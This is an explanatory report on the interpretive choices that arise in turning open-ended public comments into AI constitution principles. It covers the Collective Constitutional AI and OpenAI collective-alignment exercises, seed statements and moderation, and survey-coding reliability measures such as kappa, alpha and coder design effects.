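# Interpretive choices in turning open-ended public input into AI behavioral principles

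## The steps from a public comment to a rule for a model

A constitution is the full set of written principles that an AI developer trains a language model to follow. Each principle is one instruction about how the model should behave, such as to admit when it is unsure. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) presents it as a formal framework for how the company's models follow instructions, resolve conflicts and stay safe. Company staff write both documents, but both developers have also asked members of the public for open-ended input on how a model should behave, and have turned that input into principles or changes to existing ones.

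An open-ended response is an answer in the respondent's own words. Such answers repeat and contradict one another, some are off topic, and few are in a form that a training method can use. People or software have to screen, sort, merge, select and reword them to produce principles for a model, and every step leaves room for judgment. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) uses the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for choices of this kind, which other competent analysts could have made differently. There is a fair amount of evidence on how much these choices change the resulting principles and how a bad choice could be noticed.

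### How written principles train a model

Constitutional AI is the most direct route from a sentence to a model's behavior. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, introduced this two-stage training method to make a helpful model less harmful without paying people to label harmful answers. The method replaces those labels with a short list of principles.

In the first stage, the model answers a prompt meant to provoke something harmful. The software picks one principle at random, has the model criticize its answer in light of that principle, and then has it write a revision. In the original work, the researchers ran this cycle four times per prompt, with a new random pick each time, and then trained a model on the revised answers.

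In the second stage, that model produces two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model judges which answer better fits one principle, again picked at random. These judgments train a preference model, which scores answers. The main model then trains by reinforcement learning, with the score as its reward. The principles were used only for the harmlessness comparisons, and people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

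When public comments are turned into principles that are then picked at random, an idea's influence depends on how many principles express it and how many others are on the list, even if nobody decides to give it a weight. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles for the comparison stage and generated 182,831 comparisons. If each principle has the same chance of being picked, each governs about 11,400 comparisons, and an idea that appears in two principles governs twice as many. The revision stage also had 16 principles but only four picks per prompt, so a given principle comes up at least once for only about 23% of prompts. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that many of their principles were quite similar and that they had chosen them ad hoc for research purposes.

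### The ten steps

Ten steps lie between the question and the trained model. Actual exercises skip some of them or change the order.

1. Ask. The organizers decide whom to approach, what to ask and which examples to show.
2. Screen. They turn away people who do not qualify, such as those who have never heard of the technology.
3. Moderate. They remove responses that are abusive, unintelligible or beyond what training can change.
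4. Code. Coding means assigning responses to categories so that someone can count or compare them. The codebook is the list of categories with the rules for applying them, and the coder is the person or model that does the assigning.
5. Group. Analysts bring similar responses together, often with software. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that similar texts lie close together, and clustering sorts texts into groups by that closeness. Clustering can also sort people, for example by how they voted.
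6. Merge. Several statements that seem to make the same point become one.
7. Summarize. A person or a model condenses a group of responses into a few sentences.
8. Select. Some rule, such as a minimum level of agreement, decides which statements go forward.
9. Reword. An editor puts the surviving statements into the form that training requires. In Constitutional AI this is typically an instruction to choose the response that is more of something.
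10. Train. The developer applies the principles to a model.

### One comment along the chain

A member of the public might write, "My dad asks it about his pills. It should tell him straight when it isn't sure, and not bury that under a page of warnings." This comment combines two values, candor about uncertainty and restraint with warnings.

Either point can be lost. If the codebook allows one category per response, a coder will probably file the comment under honesty, and the complaint about warnings is gone before anyone else sees it. Or the complaint might become a separate statement, go to a vote, and lose because other participants like warnings. The principle is missing from the finished constitution in both cases, so a reader can't tell from the document whether participants voted it down or it was dropped because the codebook allowed only one category.

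An analyst can also keep the comment but change its meaning. Suppose the analyst merges it with another comment, "It should be careful with medical questions," because both are about medicine and ask for some kind of care. The resulting rule might be "Choose the response that is most cautious about medical information." A model following that rule would give the father the page of warnings, and the records would list his child's comment as one of the rule's sources.

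Weight is the least visible of the three changes. Suppose forty people ask for candor about uncertainty and one person asks for more jokes. If analysts merge all duplicates and both ideas pass selection, each becomes one principle. Training picks principles at random, so in a constitution of 75 principles, each has about a 1.3% chance of being picked. If the analysts leave candor in three slightly different versions, the constitution has 77 principles and candor's chance rises to about 3.9%.

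Neither result seems neutral. Huang and colleagues merged duplicates so that an idea would not gain weight just because several people had submitted it without seeing each other's statements. That seems reasonable, but the number of people who raise an idea unprompted is some evidence of how much it matters to them, and merging discards that evidence. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they weighted all statements equally, although some principles are likely to be more important to people than others.

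### The exercises so far

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organization that works on public input into AI, ran the first of the two main exercises in 2023. CIP saw Constitutional AI as a promising start because the public can read and help write its plain-language principles. The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, after screening out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used a modified version of Polis, a platform where people submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on those of others. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderation left 275 statements. The researchers ranked these by a measure of agreement across opinion groups and took the top ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own constitution had at the time. They merged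 and reworded these by hand into a public constitution of 75 principles. They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one on the public's and one on Anthropic's.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports the second exercise, which involved about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to read English, though they could write in their native language. Each participant looked at between 5 and 20 prompts on which people might reasonably differ, ranked four candidate answers to each, explained the ranking, rated ready-made criteria and could add their own. OpenAI did not ask them to write rules or read the Model Spec. It compared their rankings with those of a model instructed to apply the Spec, and found agreement about 80% of the time. Researchers and models then used the disagreements and participants' written reasons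 to propose changes to the Spec. Anthropic's participants wrote something close to a principle, whereas OpenAI's reacted to cases and left others to generalize from them, so OpenAI's process required a good deal more interpretation to turn a comment into a rule.

In January 2026, a follow-up paper, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), published the criteria from the OpenAI study, around 15,000 across 986 prompts. The full version of the data keeps an average of 15.4 criteria per prompt, including contradictory ones. For the core version, language models and human reviewers merged the criteria and kept at most four per prompt, all highly rated and compatible with each other. This process can remove both sides of a disagreement. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes one criterion for leaving out moral or religious commentary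 and another for giving the relevant Islamic context, while the core version has neither. Hitzig and colleagues say that other ways of aggregating would give different criteria and different scores.

Anthropic later consulted many more people in a study of nearly 81,000 Claude users, published in March 2026. The users came from 159 countries, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). The study asked how they use AI, what they hope for and what they fear, rather than what rules a model should follow. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, the team that ran the study uses its research findings in making changes to Claude's behavior.

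### What standing public input has now

The public's answers don't bind either company. OpenAI adopted some of the proposals from its 2025 study, deferred others, and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. It also said that changes higher in the Spec's hierarchy of rules were less likely to go through. OpenAI said in March 2026 that any employee can propose a change and that a broad group of internal stakeholders approves the final text. Public feedback is one regular source of updates, alongside internal findings, policy changes and new products. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganized the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and honesty. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI said then that it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, while developers and users direct the model within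 them.

Anthropic's current constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), dates from January 2026. It credits Anthropic staff, several Claude models and other contributors, and thanks external reviewers. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* described talks with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, which the company hopes "might inform" the constitution. The participants were invited experts, not a sample of the public. An analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, leaves open whether outside examiners will ever have real authority to amend the document.

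The form of the constitution has changed too. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, contrasts the earlier short list, used for automated feedback, with the 2026 text, an extended explanation of why Claude should act in certain ways. Askell and colleagues generally prefer cultivating judgment to laying down strict rules. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic includes the document in Claude's training data and has Claude generate further training examples from it. The arithmetic of random picks suits a short list, but it is much harder to work out how much weight a public comment would carry as half a paragraph in a long essay. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) found little independent guidance on writing such documents.

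It is also somewhat unclear what the public's answers are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles that people's judgments can play in training: extending the designers' own judgment, serving as evidence about some question, or carrying authority of their own. The paper places Collective Constitutional AI somewhere between evidence and authority. The difference matters at nearly every step. An analyst may discount a comment that rests on a factual mistake if comments are evidence, but doing so looks more like overruling a voter if participants have authority.

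### Why there is no answer key

An election poll can be checked against the election result, but no such result exists for an estimate of what the public wants from a language model. Huang and colleagues call "a public's preferences for LM behavior" a latent and probably contested construct. It is latent because no one can observe it directly, and contested because people disagree about which public to consider, whether a first reaction counts as much as a considered view, and how to combine conflicting views. Construct validity is whether a procedure measures what it claims to measure, and here people disagree about what should be measured. Two careful teams could define the construct differently and arrive at different constitutions, and no fact would show that one of them had made an error.

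The process is still open to criticism. Researchers can test its stability by repeating the work with other coders, another way of merging or another cut-off, and seeing which principles survive. Huang and colleagues recommend such analyses for future work. Researchers can also test traceability, meaning whether an outsider can follow each principle back to the comments behind it, and each comment forward to a principle or a stated reason for leaving it out. Both developers have released data that make part of this possible.

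The remaining check is to show participants the principle and ask whether it is what they meant. OpenAI wrote that finding the ground truth about a proposed change would require going back to people with the change and its effects on the model. It did not do this for its final proposals.

Each check can miss problems. A process can be stable because it makes the same mistake every time, and people will readily agree to a principle so vague that it commits the model to nothing. Testing against new human judgments also has limits. Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new answers to 140 of the prompts, then checked how often the crowd-written criteria ordered a pair of answers as the crowd did. The full version matched the crowd 75% of the time and the core version 76%, compared with 50% expected by chance. The criteria clearly capture something about what people prefer, but one version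 keeps the contradictions and the other removes them, and their similar scores give no reason to choose between them.

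## Asking, screening and moderating

Researchers can repeat most of the later steps on stored data, but not the first three, so they can't correct a poor choice in those steps afterward. Nobody can recover what a participant would have written in reply to a different question, or what the people who failed the screen would have contributed.

### The wording of the question

Since the 1930s, American pollsters have asked people to name the most important problem facing the country. Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans’ Issue Priorities*, tested how much the answers depend on the question's wording. In September 2009, they randomly assigned each of 906 American adults one of four versions and counted the first problem each person named.

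The traditional version asked about the country today, and 49% named the economy or unemployment while 1% named global warming or the environment. The figures were 32% and 7% when the question was about the world today, and 21% and 14% when it was about the world in the future. The last version asked for the most serious problem the world will face "if nothing is done to stop it", and 10% named the economy or unemployment while 25% named global warming or the environment. Answers to the traditional and last versions differed in much the same way in a telephone survey and a second online survey.

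All four questions are open, and none mentions the environment or the economy. Some wording changes made little difference. In the second online survey, when "serious" replaced "important" in the traditional question, the environment stayed at 1% and the economy fell only from 51% to 46%. Answers shifted more when the subject of the question changed.

Anthropic and CIP titled their page "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" and asked what rules the AI should follow. That wording invites general commands. A question about the last time a chatbot let someone down would presumably have drawn more specific complaints, like the one about a page of warnings. OpenAI asked for reactions to particular cases, but chose the cases itself.

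The voting format may also explain some of the high agreement. Anthropic's participants voted to agree, disagree or pass on single statements. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* warns that less educated and less informed people are more inclined to agree with whatever statement they are shown, and recommends offering a choice between two alternatives instead. The effect is probably smaller on a web page than with an interviewer present.

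### Lists and open answers

Giving people a list of options changes their answers a good deal. After the 2008 presidential election, a poll asked voters which issue had mattered most to their vote. According to Pew Research Center, 58% of those who heard a list of five issues chose the economy, but only 35% of those who answered in their own words named it. The other four issues were also chosen more often when they were listed. People who heard the list could still give an answer that wasn't on it, but only 8% did, compared with 43% of those who answered in their own words.

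Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser ran some of the best-known comparisons of open and closed questions, including one on what people most want in a job, which Bit by Bit's *Wiki surveys* reproduces. In a passage that Rosenfeld Media quotes, they conclude that their results don't strongly support the superiority of open questions, but that dropping them would be a serious mistake, partly because the meaningful alternatives are sometimes too many or too complex to list. That seems to apply to chatbot behavior.

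Polis, the platform in the Anthropic exercise, mixes the two forms, since people vote on a list of statements and can add their own. Huang and colleagues modified it so that participants had to cast 30 votes, or vote on every available statement if there were fewer, before they could write anything. The rule reduced duplicates and nonsense, but it also meant people had read up to 30 statements before writing their own. Pew Research Center usually puts open questions near the start of a survey because people who have just answered closed questions on a topic are much more likely to mention the ideas in them.

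The instructions also invited people to add a rule if they thought a good one was missing. Everyone who wrote a rule had been prompted, and people who had already seen their idea on the list had little reason to submit it. So the number of people who submitted an idea is a poor guide to how many had it in mind.

### Who leaves the box empty

People skip open questions more often than closed ones. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* covers 92 open questions from its online panel. On average, about 18% of people skipped them, compared with 1% to 2% for closed questions. Only 3% of Democrats declined to name their preferred presidential candidate, while 52% of respondents skipped a question about further measures to reduce racial inequality. The mental effort a question required was the factor most strongly related to whether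 people answered. Inventing a rule for an AI system is surely closer to answering the question about racial inequality than to naming a candidate.

Some groups skip open-ended questions more often than others. Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* (2023) examines 30 questions put to representative samples of US adults. Women, younger adults, Black and Hispanic adults and people with less formal education were less likely to answer. Median nonresponse was 13% among supporters of either party and 31% among people who leaned toward neither. Among those who answered, people with a postgraduate degree wrote an average of 107 characters, compared with 74 for those with a high school education or less. Answers averaged 113 characters on a computer and 80 on a phone. Many of these gaps are modest, but longer answers often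 contain more ideas, so the same people gain influence both by answering more often and by writing more.

Writing was optional in the Anthropic exercise, so a representative sample of participants may not have produced a representative set of statements. Huang and colleagues did not break down their analysis by demographic group, for reasons of privacy and ethics. Voting helps somewhat, because people who write nothing can still vote, but only on statements that someone else wrote.

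A respondent may also have a chatbot write the answer. This would be a more serious problem here than in most surveys, because the developer would record an existing model's idea of good behavior as the public's. Such text would probably pass moderation more often than a hurried human sentence, since it tends to be grammatical and on topic. Huang and colleagues removed participants they judged invalid, but they describe no check for machine-written statements. Organizers can log pasted text, compare typing time with length, or ask people afterwards, though none of these would be conclusive.

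### The familiarity screen

The Anthropic exercise used two questions to screen for familiarity with generative AI. One asked what topics people had discussed with friends or family in the last month, and the other what news articles they had read in the last four months. Generative AI was one of several options in each. Huang and colleagues describe the screen in their main text as if either answer was enough, but in their appendix they require both. The difference could be large, and they don't report how many people failed the screen.

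They added the screen because pilots without it drew spam and off-topic statements, and other ways of educating participants about the subject had not solved the problem. They assumed that the screen would not bias the sample too much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. This is weak support, because the screen required people to have recently read about the technology and also talked about it, which is much more demanding than having heard of a product.

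Matching the sample to the population on demographic traits doesn't restore the views of people with little interest in AI, which may differ from those of other people. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024), reporting on a public forum Meta held about chatbots, found that people who did not use AI were much less willing than users to accept offensive chatbots. The gaps between the two groups generally narrowed after deliberation. This is only indirect evidence about Anthropic's screen, because using AI is not the same as having read about it. But it suggests that organizers could admit newcomers and give them time to learn and discuss, though this would cost more.

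Summaries also tend to omit the screen. In a policy memo two months after the first results, Huang and colleagues called the participants a "roughly representative sample" of US adults without mentioning the screen. A more accurate description would be US adults who had been following the news about generative AI in 2023.

### The 21 seed statements

Seed statements are examples that organizers enter before the public takes part. According to *Seed Comments*, a guide from The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, seeds give the first participants something to vote on, set the tone and teach people how to write a good comment. In Anthropic's pilots without seeds, participants were often confused and proposed things outside the scope of the exercise. The final version had 21 seeds, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution.

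Huang and colleagues think the seeds probably made no material difference to the result, because 275 statements remained after moderation and only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seeds. But nine of the 21 seeds reappear among the 75 principles in the public constitution, alone or merged with other statements, which gives some reason to doubt that conclusion.

| Seed | Content | Principle | Form | From Anthropic's constitution |
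|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Be as helpful as possible to the user | 31 | Merged | No |
| 3 | Say nothing racist or sexist | 60 | Merged | No |
| 4 | Don't be threatening or aggressive | 20 | Alone | Yes |
| 5 | Cause no harm to the user or anyone else | 57 | Merged | No |
| 6 | Act on universal human equality | 65 | Merged | Yes |
| 7 | Respect rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment | 40 | Alone | Yes |
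| 8 | Don't endorse torture, slavery or cruelty | 25 | Alone | Yes |
| 13 | Don't threaten humanity | 24 | Merged | Yes |
| 14 | Give information only when very confident of it | 68 | Alone | No |

Two more come close. Seed 2, on balance in political controversies, resembles principle 23, and seed 11, on conspiracy theories, resembles principle 43.

For six of the nine, the evidence is stronger than resemblance. Seeds 1, 3, 5, 6, 13 and 14 appear word for word in Huang and colleagues' published list of the public statements they treated as overlapping. The organizers' statements evidently stayed in the pool with the public's and were counted as public statements when they were selected. About one in eight principles contains wording the organizers supplied.

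This also affects a comparison between the two constitutions. Huang and colleagues found that the concepts in the two overlapped by roughly 50%, and gave principle 40 as an example of a public principle similar to Anthropic's. But principle 40 is seed 7 almost verbatim, and the organizers had adapted seed 7 from Anthropic's constitution. Five principles have this history, which is too few to explain the overlap, but they shouldn't count as independent agreement.

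None of this proves that the constitution would have had different content without the seeds. The nine seeds that reappear in it may be things that most people agree with. The organizers had tagged eight of the 21 seeds as potentially controversial, and none of those eight reappears. The seeds also didn't do unusually well in the vote. The median statement scored 0.70 on the measure of agreement and the effective cut-off was 0.723, so slightly under half of all statements passed, about the same share as the seeds (nine of 21). Participants also wrote some similar statements themselves, such as "AI should not encourage racism".

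Moderation hides part of the evidence. Moderators removed duplicates, and the seeds were there before participants submitted anything. If a participant independently wrote that the AI should never endorse torture, a moderator could have rejected the statement because seed 8 already covered it. The project released its data, so a search of the rejected statements could show whether any participant wrote this, which the final list can't.

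Huang and colleagues are probably right that later voters saw few of the seed statements. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* explains that Polis favors statements that are new, that help to separate opinion groups or that seem likely to attract consensus. Seeds therefore become less likely to be shown as they age, although the project's *Semi Randomly* adds that any accepted statement may come up for any participant at any time. With purely random selection from the final pool, a person who voted on 40 statements would have seen about three seeds.

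But the seeds could have influenced later voters who didn't see them. The first participants read the seeds and wrote statements in a similar style, and the next participants read those. To measure this, organizers would have to randomly assign participants to separate conversations with different seeds and compare the statements they wrote.

### From 1,127 statements to 275

Moderation removed about three quarters of the submitted statements, more than any later step. Huang and colleagues report that CIP moderated alone, using criteria set in advance. It rejected statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant, badly phrased or technically infeasible, and those about product capabilities instead of values. The published accounts don't break down the 852 removals by reason. If most were gibberish and exact repeats, little was lost, but if a few hundred were removed for phrasing,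 infeasibility or being about product capabilities, the moderators had a large influence on the constitution.

Where possible, CIP rewrote a statement instead of deleting it. "Never sexually harass" became "The AI should never sexually harass users." The added word "users" narrows the meaning, though the edit looks like a grammar correction. The original would also cover a harassing message that a user asks the model to write to a colleague.

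Rewriting can also break the link between a statement and its author. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* recommends that moderators reject a comment containing two ideas, split it and enter the parts as seeds. Seeds aren't attached to a participant's account. Participants also aren't told whether a moderator accepted their comment, so they can't object to a bad edit.

The hardest category is irrelevance. Huang and colleagues removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model could not report anything, and "The AI should be up to date with all current events" because that takes more than a change to the constitution. Another rejected statement would have barred people with a criminal record from using the AI. All three are on topic in the ordinary sense. The first is about what an AI owes to people other than its user, and the last is about who should have access.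 They were irrelevant only to Constitutional AI, which can make a model prefer one answer to another but can't give it new abilities or decide who can use it.

What a model can be trained to do also depends on the product and the date. A chatbot that can only write replies can't report a crime, but one with access to email could, so public opinion on whether it should would be very relevant.

The moderators applied the test inconsistently, perhaps unavoidably. "AI should be an ordained minister" went to the vote and lost. A statement about learning from mistakes became principle 63, although the model could not learn from its conversations. When Huang and colleagues asked the model trained on the public constitution whether it could learn new things, it replied that it was continuously learning. The model trained on Anthropic's constitution correctly denied this.

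A separate label, such as "outside this method", would describe these statements more accurately than "irrelevant". Moderators could still keep them out of training, but the developer would have a record of them to pass to whoever decides on product features and access. Putting them to a vote would also show how many people cared about them.

### Warning signs and what to log

Outsiders can spot some problems at this stage. A principle may closely match the wording of an example the organizers supplied, or the organizers may claim to represent the public without reporting how many people they screened out. If a large number of statements were marked "irrelevant", they are worth reading, especially if many people independently wrote the same thing. It is also a bad sign if two moderators often disagree about what to remove from the same sample of statements.

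Organizers can make most of these checks possible by keeping a few records:

- the exact questions, instructions and examples that participants saw, including those from pilots
- the number of people who failed each screening question, with their demographics
- how many people wrote something, how much they wrote and on what device, by demographic group
- the statements each person had seen before writing
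- a permanent mark on every seed, with its source, that follows it into the final principles
- the original text of every submission, and the moderator's decision, reason and any rewrite
- a separate code for statements that the training method can't act on

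## Coding answers by hand and measuring coder effects

After moderation, someone has to code each remaining response by deciding what it is about. In the Anthropic exercise, moderators were in effect coding when they marked a statement as irrelevant or as a duplicate, as were researchers when they judged which statements overlapped. Two careful people will make some of these decisions differently. Survey researchers have measured how often this happens and how much it matters, but mostly for answers about jobs, daily activities and politics, so their figures are only a rough guide to comments about AI.

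### Building a codebook

An analyst usually begins by reading a sample of the responses and drafting categories. Each category needs a definition, some examples and a rule for close cases. An entry for "fewer warnings" might cover requests to shorten or leave out disclaimers and referrals to professionals, but not complaints about refusals, which would have their own category. It also needs a rule for "just get to the point", which may or may not be about warnings. An analyst can instead start from a ready-made list, such as the headings of a developer's existing constitution. This is quicker, but a comment on something the constitution doesn't cover will probably end up under "other".

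The American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters, describes how to apply a codebook in its *2008 Open Ended Coding Project*. Two or more coders first try the rules on part of the data. If they often disagree, the analyst rewrites the rules or retrains the coders. The coders then work through all the responses without discussing them, and one person answers any questions for everyone at once. They compare results only at the end, when they explain their choices and settle on a single code. ANES recommends publishing the rules, the level of agreement and the responses themselves.

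Smaller projects can follow much the same procedure. In the studies behind *Online Appendix. Coding Design for Open-Ended Responses*, two student coders practiced on pilot data until they agreed 90% of the time. They then coded the answers independently and in random order, without knowing which version of the experiment each respondent had seen.

Before 2008, one person typically coded the ANES answers, and ANES found no reports of how reliable that coding was. The codebook for what voters liked and disliked about candidates had nearly 600 categories, but in 1996, 30 of them accounted for 60% of the answers, and coders never used 42% of the categories. Definitions also changed between elections. A category that covered poor people, needy people and the unemployed in 1996 covered poor, needy and disabled people by 2000, so the new definition could explain a rise or fall in mentions of that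 group. A developer that consults the public every year and revises its codebook each time would have the same problem.

ANES also recommends mutually exclusive categories, but under that rule the comment about the father's pills would lose one of its two points. The analyst can split such a comment in two before coding, or treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question. The second option seems better here because it keeps the comment whole. *How to Improve Coding for Open-Ended Survey Data* points out that any scheme loses some information, but the researcher who designs the codes often has some control over which information is lost.

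### Measures of agreement

Suppose two coders, Ana and Ben, read the same 100 responses and mark whether each one asks for fewer warnings.

| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: yes | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Ana: no | 1 | 91 | 92 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of responses on which both made the same decision. Here it is (3 + 91) / 100, or 94%.

Most of that 94% comes from responses that plainly have nothing to do with warnings. If Ana said yes to a random 8% of responses and Ben to a random 4%, they would still agree on 0.08 × 0.04 + 0.92 × 0.96 = 0.886, or 88.6% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how far the coders got beyond chance, as a share of the furthest they could have got:

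kappa = (0.940 − 0.886) / (1 − 0.886) = 0.47

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, starts from disagreement instead. Ana and Ben made 200 decisions between them, 12 yes and 188 no. Two decisions drawn at random from that pool would differ with probability 2 × 12 × 188 / (200 × 199) = 0.113. The coders actually differed on 0.06 of the responses, so:

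alpha = 1 − 0.06 / 0.113 = 0.47

Kappa and alpha are nearly always close in a simple case like this one. Alpha can also be used with more than two coders and with missing data. Kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each coder uses each code, so it is slightly higher when two coders favor different codes.

Another figure, perhaps easier to interpret, is how likely one coder is to say yes to a response when the other does. The table has 12 yes decisions, and six of them match a yes from the other coder, so the figure is 50%. The same calculation for "no" gives 97%. Percent agreement is the average of these two figures, weighted by how often the coders use each category, and they use "no" 94% of the time.

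All of these figures require at least two coders. Krippendorff, in *Intercoder Agreement with ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes stability, whether a coder makes the same decisions on a second pass, from replicability, whether different coders working separately from the same instructions reach the same result. Someone who codes alone can test only stability.

### Errors that lean the same way

Ana marked answers as asking for fewer warnings twice as often as Ben did. The analysts would have reported that 8% of people wanted fewer warnings if Ana had coded every answer, but 4% if Ben had.

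Some coding errors are random, such as when a coder skips a line or picks the wrong box. Errors are correlated when one coder errs the same way throughout, for example by counting any complaint about long answers as a complaint about warnings. Sturgis (2004), in *The Effect of Coding Error on Time Use Surveys Estimates*, explains that ordinary formulas for the margin of error allow for random coding error but not for correlated error. Analysts who ignore correlated error will be too confident in their results and will tend to overestimate differences between groups.

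The coder design effect is the factor by which correlated error inflates the variance of an estimate:

coder design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)(1 − K)

- ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors that one coder makes on different responses. It is 0 if coders have no lean.
- m is the average number of responses per coder.
- K is the reliability of the category, where 1 means that coding adds no error. In practice researchers use percent agreement or kappa.

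The formula follows from adding up variances. For a single category, each response is scored 1 for yes and 0 for no, and σ² is the variance of these scores. A share K of that variance reflects real differences between responses, and the remaining 1 − K is coding error. Two errors by the same coder have correlation ρ, so two scores from the same coder have covariance ρ(1 − K)σ², while scores from different coders have zero covariance.

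The variance of the average of n scores is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances, and each score shares a coder with m − 1 others, so the result is:

[nσ² + n(m − 1)ρ(1 − K)σ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + ρ(m − 1)(1 − K)]

The textbook formula gives σ²/n, and the part in brackets is the design effect. Survey researchers apply similar reasoning to interviewers, because each interviewer's habits make the answers they collect more alike.

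Published definitions of rho are not entirely consistent with this. Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines' *Appendix C (Coder Design Effect)* defines it as the variance between coders divided by the sum of the variance between and within coders. If that sum includes real differences between responses, rho is already a share of all the variance, and also multiplying by 1 − K makes the design effect too small. Anyone using the formula should check how rho was estimated.

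Suppose a project has 1,000 responses, with ρ = 0.02 and K = 0.8. The effective sample is the number of responses that would give the same precision if coders had no lean.

| Coders | Responses each | Design effect | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | about 5 | about 200 |
| 2 | 500 | about 3 | about 330 |
| 4 | 250 | about 2 | about 500 |
| 10 | 100 | about 1.4 | about 720 |

If 20% of the responses ask for candor, the usual margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. Accounting for coder effects raises it to about 3.5 points with four coders and about 5.5 with one.

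Recruiting more participants does little to help. With these values, one coder who reads 10,000 responses gives an effective sample of about 244, and no number of responses can raise it above 250. The same limit would apply to a language model that coded everything alone, if its lean were the same size.

A project with one coder also can't detect the problem from its own data, because rho depends on how coders differ. The remedy is to use several coders and give each a random share of the responses. Random assignment matters a lot in a study like OpenAI's, which had participants in 19 countries. If one person coded all the Brazilian answers and another all the Indian ones, a difference between the coders would look like a difference between the countries. Language may make some of this unavoidable, but coders can at least code the same translated subset of answers.

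### How large coder effects are in practice

In *A Study of Coder Variability*, Kalton and Stowell (1979) had six professional coders code a sample of answers to six survey questions. They found sizeable unreliability, especially in general and catch-all categories. Correlations within coders were generally small, but Kalton and Stowell noted that even small ones can greatly reduce a survey's precision.

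The finding on catch-all categories is a worry for anyone coding comments about AI. When an unusual idea doesn't fit the named categories, one coder will tend to file it under "other", while another may stretch a named category to fit it. Broad headings such as "be ethical" or "be safe" probably work as catch-alls too, since nearly any comment about a chatbot could go under them.

Sturgis's study gives the most detailed figures. In the 2000 UK Time Use Survey, people wrote in their own words what they did in each ten minutes of a day. Seven coders assigned activity codes to more than 21,000 of these diaries, about 3,000 each. Five of them later coded the same 40 diaries so that Sturgis could compare their coding on ten broad categories.

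Overall, 94% of paired decisions matched, and each of the five coders scored 94% or 95%. Agreement varied much more by category. When one coder chose personal care, a second coder agreed 97% of the time, but for social life the figure was 79%. Personal care made up 44% of all codes and social life less than 6%. Personal care includes sleep, which respondents recorded by drawing a line down the page, so coders had almost nothing to disagree about.

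| Category | Share of codes | Agreement | Rho | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care | 43.6% | 97.2% | 0.004 | 1.3 |
| Household and family care | 15.4% | 91.2% | 0.006 | 2.6 |
| Social life | 5.5% | 78.6% | 0.016 | 11.3 |
| Sports and outdoor activities | 1.8% | 82.3% | 0.019 | 11.1 |
| Hobbies and games | 2.5% | 89.9% | 0.034 | 11.3 |

Correlated error inflated the variance about elevenfold for the category "social life, sports and hobbies", which makes the true margin of error more than three times the usual one. Coders agreed nearly 90% of the time in this category, and the inflation came mainly from each coder tending to lean the same way when they did disagree. Voluntary work had slightly lower agreement, at 87%, but its estimated rho was zero, so correlated error did not inflate its variance (a design effect of 1). Ranking the two categories by agreement alone would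 therefore put them in the wrong order.

These figures are imprecise because five coders are too few to estimate closely how coders differ. The 95% interval for rho in the hobbies category runs from about 0.009 to 0.25, which by the formula would put the design effect between about 4 and 76. Sturgis also warns that the survey agency chose the 40 diaries to cover all the categories rather than at random.

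A workload of 3,000 diaries is also far heavier than a public-input exercise would normally require. With the hobbies values for rho and agreement, having one coder read all 1,127 statements in the Anthropic exercise would give a design effect of about 4.9, and splitting them among four coders would reduce it to about 2. Coder effects may be smaller in other kinds of coding. Sturgis cites a British study of occupations in which rho was never above 0.0058 and overall reliability was 0.78. With those figures, one coder reading 1,000 answers would give a design effect of at most about 2.3.

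Sturgis recommends keeping each coder's workload at 500 or below, which holds the factor to about 3 when rho is 2% and reliability is 0.8. A project has to weigh the added precision against the expense of training and employing more coders, but a few hundred short comments per person is a fairly modest requirement.

### Longer answers

Frederick Conrad and Mick Couper analyzed 32,362 job descriptions from a US government survey, each coded by two people. The coders agreed less often on longer descriptions than on shorter ones, according to a summary in ANES's *Conference on Optimal Coding of Open-Ended Survey Data*. Conrad and Couper had expected longer descriptions to be easier to code.

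Conrad, Couper and Sakshaug (2016), in *Classifying open-ended reports*, then wrote 800 descriptions of their own to separate length from other features. They found that extra words lowered agreement when the job's name was easy to classify, perhaps because they suggested other categories, and raised it slightly when the name was difficult.

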